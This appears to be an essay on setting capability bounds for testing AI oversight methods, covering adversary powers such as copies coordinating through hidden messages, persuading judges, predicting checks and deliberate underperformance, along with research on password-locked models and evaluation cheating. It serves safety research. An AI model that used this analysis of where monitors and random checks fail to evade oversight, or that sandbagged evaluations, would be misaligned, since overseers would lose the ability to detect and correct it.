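Researchers who agree to test alignment proposals under the same capability limit still have to write the limit down and decide what to do about attacks they did not anticipate. The procedure below combines rules from cryptography, NIST's competitions and security engineering, but it is not an established standard.

1. Define failure, so that an outside referee can tell whether a method failed without asking its supporters.
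2. List the powers that the adversary may have.
3. Divide each power into levels, each of which includes everything below it.
4. Fix the defender's budget of computation, training data and human review.
5. Design attacks for each method separately, with about the same effort for each.
6. If an attack needs a power that is not on the list, either reject the attack or add the power and test every method again.

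Researchers should complete the first four steps before anyone looks for attacks. The last step stops critics from giving the model a new power to defeat one method, then leaving that power out when they test another. Suppose persuasion is not yet on the list, and a critic shows that random checks fail if the model can talk a reviewer into skipping one. If the researchers add persuasion, they also have to ask whether the model could persuade the people who read the reports in review by a copy. Any method that has already passed must pass again with persuasion on the list.

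The table suggests five powers. The levels are only illustrations.

| Power | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the training process | Knows published descriptions of the method | Also recognises most tests | Also predicts which outputs people will check |
| Reasoning without visible steps | Solves one-minute problems without writing anything down | One-hour problems | One-week problems |
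| Coordination between copies | Two copies pick the same option out of 100 without communicating | They also hide 10 bits in each message | They also hide 1,000 bits |
| Persuasion of judges | Gets 10% of judges to accept a false answer | 50% | 90% |
| Breaking standard cryptography | Exploits known weaknesses | Finds new attacks on candidate schemes | Breaks standards in wide use |

A model has level 0 in a power if it can't do what level 1 describes. The capability bound is a list of five numbers, one for each power. Claude's attack on HAWK, described earlier, suggests that the last number should already be at least 2.

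The powers can overlap. If developers use the AES cipher to generate an unpredictable schedule of checks, a model that breaks AES may be able to work out the schedule. Researchers who allow level 3 in cryptography would then have to allow level 3 in knowledge too, unless the developers take their random numbers from a physical source.

### Breaking thresholds

When only one power varies, a single number can describe how much a method withstands. Let A(c) be the class of adversaries with capability up to c, and let r be the worst outcome that developers will accept. The breaking threshold of a method p is the lowest c at which

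min over a in A(c) of u(p, a) < r.

Because each class includes the weaker ones, a method that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. Of two methods, the better one is the one that first fails at a higher level.

Thresholds can separate methods that tie in an unlimited worst case, such as ARC's penalties on complexity and on computation time. Suppose that each penalty makes training choose whichever reporter costs less, and that a predictor of size N leads to the following invented costs:

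- The direct translator takes 10√N bits to describe and N operations to run.
- The human simulator takes 10^6 bits and 10^9 operations, whatever the size of the predictor.

The complexity penalty favours the honest translator as long as 10√N is less than 10^6, so it fails at N = 10^10. The speed penalty fails at N = 10^9.

| Predictor size | Translator's bits | Translator's operations | Complexity penalty | Speed penalty |
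|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 10^5 | 10^8 | Holds | Holds |
| 2.5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^5 | 2.5 × 10^9 | Holds | Fails |
| 10^12 | 10^7 | 10^12 | Fails | Fails |

The complexity penalty therefore works for predictors up to ten times larger. But suppose the developers find harder training questions, and the simulator needs 10^11 operations to work out what a person would answer. The speed penalty's threshold rises to 10^11 while the complexity penalty's stays at 10^10, so the speed penalty now works for larger predictors. The thresholds are equal when the simulator needs 10^10 operations. A developer choosing between the penalties should therefore measure how much computation it takes to imitate people's answers. Knowing only that both penalties fail would not have shown the need for this measurement.

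The ranking also depends on the length of the translator's description. If the description takes 20√N bits instead of 10√N, the complexity penalty breaks at 2.5 × 10^9 instead of 10^10. If it takes more than about 32√N bits, the complexity penalty breaks before the speed penalty, even with the original simulator.

Adding the two penalties together helps only to a limited extent, because the combined threshold lies between the two original ones. If the total penalty is bits/10^6 + operations/10^9, the simulator's total is 2, and the translator's total reaches 2 when N is 1.6 × 10^9. Any other positive weights would also give a threshold between the original two, because the translator has the lower penalty on both measures below both thresholds and the higher penalty on both above them. ARC's precaution of training a separate reporter with each penalty, and heeding a report of tampering from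 either, would work up to N = 10^10, but it would require training two reporters and might produce more false alarms.

### The same idea in info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a similar measure in info-gap decision theory, which is meant for choices where nobody can assign reliable probabilities. An analyst starts from a best estimate of some uncertain quantity and surrounds it with a range of possible values, U(h), that widens as h grows. The robustness of a decision is the largest h at which even the worst value in the range gives an acceptable result:

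robustness(p) = max { h : min over v in U(h) of R(p, v) ≥ r },

where R(p, v) is the result of decision p if the true value is v. Suppose engineers estimate that a bridge will carry at most 100 tonnes. A design that is safe up to 130 tonnes has a robustness of 30, and one that is safe up to 115 has a robustness of 15.

Ben-Haim emphasises that a ranking by robustness can depend on r, the result that counts as good enough. For an example in alignment, suppose that when a model has capability c, random checks let through at most (2 + c)% of harmful outputs and review by a copy lets through at most 2c%. If developers tolerate 2%, random checks are acceptable only at capability 0 and review by a copy up to capability 1. If they tolerate 6%, the ranking reverses, because random checks are acceptable up to capability 4 and review by a copy only up to capability 3. Researchers therefore have to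 include the tolerance in the definition of failure and fix it before they see the results.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the best-known critic of info-gap theory, argues that it is a version of the worst-case rule Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, and that it examines only possibilities near an initial guess. If people are as uncertain as the theory supposes, that guess may be far from the truth, and a decision that is robust near the guess may do badly in the actual situation. Defenders reply that the ordinary worst-case rule requires an analyst to say in advance how bad things could get, whereas info-gap analysis widens the range of possibilities until the decision fails.

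Sniedovich's point about worst cases also applies to breaking thresholds, which replace one worst-case test with a series of them. His objection to the guess is weaker here, because the series starts from the weakest adversary rather than an estimate. But a threshold depends on the scale used to order the adversaries. The example above assumed that only size makes a predictor dangerous. A small predictor with very alien concepts might need a long translator and defeat the complexity penalty at N = 10^7, and a threshold calculated from typical predictors would not account for it. The difference between two thresholds also doesn't matter in practice if models have already passed both.

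### Several powers at once

Rating five powers from 0 to 3 gives 4^5 = 1,024 possible bounds. One bound is at least as strong as another only if it is at least as high in every power, and about 19% of randomly chosen pairs can be ranked this way. Abilities tend to improve together in real models, so their bounds would be easier to rank than random ones, but many pairs still could not be ranked.

A method then has a set of breaking points instead of a single threshold. Take three methods:

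| Method | Fails if the model reaches |
|---|---|
| Random checks | Knowledge 3 |
| Review by a copy | Coordination 2 |
| Announced checks | Knowledge 2 or persuasion 3 |

Random checks hold in every case where announced checks hold, and in some where announced checks fail, so developers can drop announced checks. Random checks and review by a copy still can't be ranked against each other. A partial order can therefore rule out inferior methods without identifying a single best one.

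Developers could choose between the remaining two by forecasting which power models will gain first. If models are likely to predict checks before they can hide ten bits in a message, review by a copy will probably last longer. Adding up the five levels would also produce a ranking, but it assumes that one level of persuasion counts as much as one level of cryptography. NIST's dispute over memory shows how much can depend on how different quantities are weighed against each other.

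### How many assumptions can fail

A breaking threshold measures how far one assumption about the model can be relaxed before a method fails. Demski's "safety margin" counts how many assumptions can be false while at least one strong argument for safety remains. A method with a single argument has a margin of zero, because the argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. Demski would still welcome a method with one strong argument, since he thinks the field has none yet.

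The two measures can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan has a single argument that holds unless the model's persuasion skill reaches level 3. Another has two arguments, one that assumes the model can't predict checks and one that assumes its copies can't coordinate. The second plan has a margin of one and the first has none, but a model with modest skill at both prediction and coordination could defeat only the second.

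The count also includes assumptions separately even when one power would defeat several of them. If the second plan relies on AES both to hide the schedule of checks and to keep the copies' messages apart, a model that breaks AES defeats both arguments and leaves no safety margin, whatever the count. Researchers could guard against this by also counting how many of the listed powers a model would need to defeat the plan.

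Weaker arguments can inflate the margin. In Demski's example, a paper reports an impressive margin of six, but a careful reader finds none of its arguments conclusive. A threshold of 10^10 can mislead in the same way if its inputs are guesses. In the example of the two penalties, the crossover is the useful result because it identifies the quantity worth measuring.

### Measuring general ability

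To connect levels with real models, researchers need measurements that different teams can repeat. One candidate is the 50% time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates how long people take on more than a hundred software tasks, has the model attempt each one six times, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

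The tasks are too easy to measure newer models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When they presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that measuring these abilities is getting harder.

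A 50% horizon is an awkward limit for a worst-case adversary, which may need to succeed only once. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. The same curve predicts a 10% success rate on tasks of about 128 hours, but this does not necessarily mean that ten attempts at one such task would include a success. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model looking for a way past its safeguards could choose the kind of task it always succeeds at.

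The figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for differences in how long people take on the same task. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a limit of eight hours could mean anything from about 3.5 to 18.4 hours. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America says they did on METR's original plot, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to nearly five months of progress. The growth rate is much more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

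Equal ratios between horizons are not equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Breaking thresholds can still be compared, because that needs only the order of the levels, but the unequal steps would affect a claim that one method withstands models "ten times as capable" as another.

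Real work can also differ greatly from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. Researchers who limit an adversary to "one-week tasks" in a threat model therefore have to specify which tasks they mean.

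### One index or several

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the index, the highest score on 1 September 2026 was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The scores of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fall inside that interval. A limit of 162 would exclude Claude Fable 5 and allow the other three, though the data can't show that it is more capable. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval spans five or six months of progress.

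The index measures only what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and admits that developers can make a model look more capable than it is by training it for particular benchmarks. A point on the scale also doesn't represent a fixed amount of any particular ability, so a rise from 140 to 150 may add more or less of that ability than a rise from 150 to 160.

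Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further with rewards. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing the training or test format, and a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

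These figures, from the same summary, illustrate the first drawback. Lower loss means better prediction, and the index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the three but scores 12 points below o3. A rule that allows only models with a loss above 0.89 would therefore admit o3 and exclude GPT-4.5, while a rule that allows only scores below 140 would do the opposite. Two analysts could both assume a model "no stronger than GPT-4.5" and still use different adversaries.

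Researchers also can't apply one company's figure to another. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable. Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes about the group. A shared bound would therefore need aamount of testing common to all companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside party could fairly easily make a common dataset for measuring loss.

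They also explain how a developer could cheat. Suppose a company trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero and the test text contains a Z, its loss is infinite, so it looks like a very poor predictor. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company trains its model to predict several words at once.

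None of these measures would show how well copies of a model can coordinate, how well it persuades judges of false answers, or how much it can work out without visible steps. METR's tasks include cybersecurity but do not directly measure the ability to break standard ciphers. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to combine general capability with measures of how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The measure of evading monitoring is closer to what a worst-case analyst needs, although it still mixes several of the five powers.

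Researchers could test some capabilities separately. To measure coordination, they could ask two copies of a model, in separate conversations, to pick the same option out of 100. The copies would match 1% of the time by chance. For persuasion, they could have a model argue for assigned false answers and measure how often judges accept them, as in the consultancy experiments. For hidden reasoning, they could require an immediate answer and find the hardest problems the model still solves.

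### Abilities that tests fail to find

A capability bound has to be an upper limit on what a model can do, but a test result gives only a lower limit. The model may be deliberately underperforming, or testers may not have found how to elicit everything it can do.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) studied this with models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained language models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Models trained with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing, were harder to unlock than ordinary password-locked models.

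Hofstätter and colleagues compared three ways to reveal a model's hidden abilities: prompting, which changes the instructions or adds examples; activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it runs; and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the full ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the circuit-breaking models. Combining techniques seemed to help, but they recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

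The choice of technique can change the adversary without anyone noticing. Suppose a model reaches persuasion level 1 with prompting and level 2 with fine-tuning. If researchers fine-tune the model that attacks one method and only prompt the model that attacks another, they have tested the two methods against different adversaries, even if both started from the same model. The written procedure should therefore specify how hard evaluators must try to bring out each capability, and evaluators should make the same effort for every method.

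Fine-tuning has limits too. Evaluators need access to the model's parameters and usually some examples of the ability being tested, but nobody can supply examples of a plan beyond human understanding. Researchers also trained the locked models to hide their abilities, and a model that hides abilities without being trained to might resist further training in ways the locked models did not.

Evaluators can also look for signs that a model is holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning during its evaluation. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Written reasoning is useful evidence when a model has to write its reasoning down, but much weaker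 when the model can plan an attack without visible steps. If a threat model allows the adversary to plan this way, researchers can't rely on written reasoning to show that its other capabilities are within the bound.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors read a company's training code and data and run their own training pass to bring out hidden abilities. This would catch a developer who hides what a model can do, and might also catch a model that hides its own abilities.

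### When the limit goes out of date

Researchers who set a bound must also decide how long to trust it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, and its 2026 results show how quickly a bound can become outdated. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to *How good is Mythos?*, it finished all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts.

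AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike the earlier networks, it had no planted weakness for a model to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. Researchers writing a threat model that summer might reasonably have assumed that no available model could break into such a network unaided.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two newer models had done so in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

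| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show how they would fare against an alert company. But a bound should describe what a model could do without its safeguards, and by that standard the assumption made in the summer held for about four months.

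The test is also less useful now because both Astra models solved every completed run, so success rates can't distinguish them from each other or from a stronger model. Researchers can still compare time and cost, which both fell by more than half from one model to the next, but AISI will need a harder network to find the new upper limit.

Other measurements suggest that limits will expire sooner than they used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to figures for 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a margin of 0.022 would last about seven weeks instead of a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as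 they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

By the margin formula from the discussion of Google DeepMind's plan, if developers test every three months and need six months to replace a safeguard, the safeguard has to withstand nine months of progress. That is 10.5 points at 14 index points a year, or 21 points at twice that rate. A 21-point gain is larger than the difference between the score of o1, released in December 2024, and the best score in September 2026.

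No model with that many extra points exists to test against. Researchers can create a similar gap by weakening the defence, for example by using an older model as the judge. But a weak judge facing today's model is only a rough substitute for today's judge facing a future model. The written bound should therefore include a date and an event that ends it, such as the first time any model exceeds a listed level. Researchers would then raise the limit and retest every method, including those already approved.
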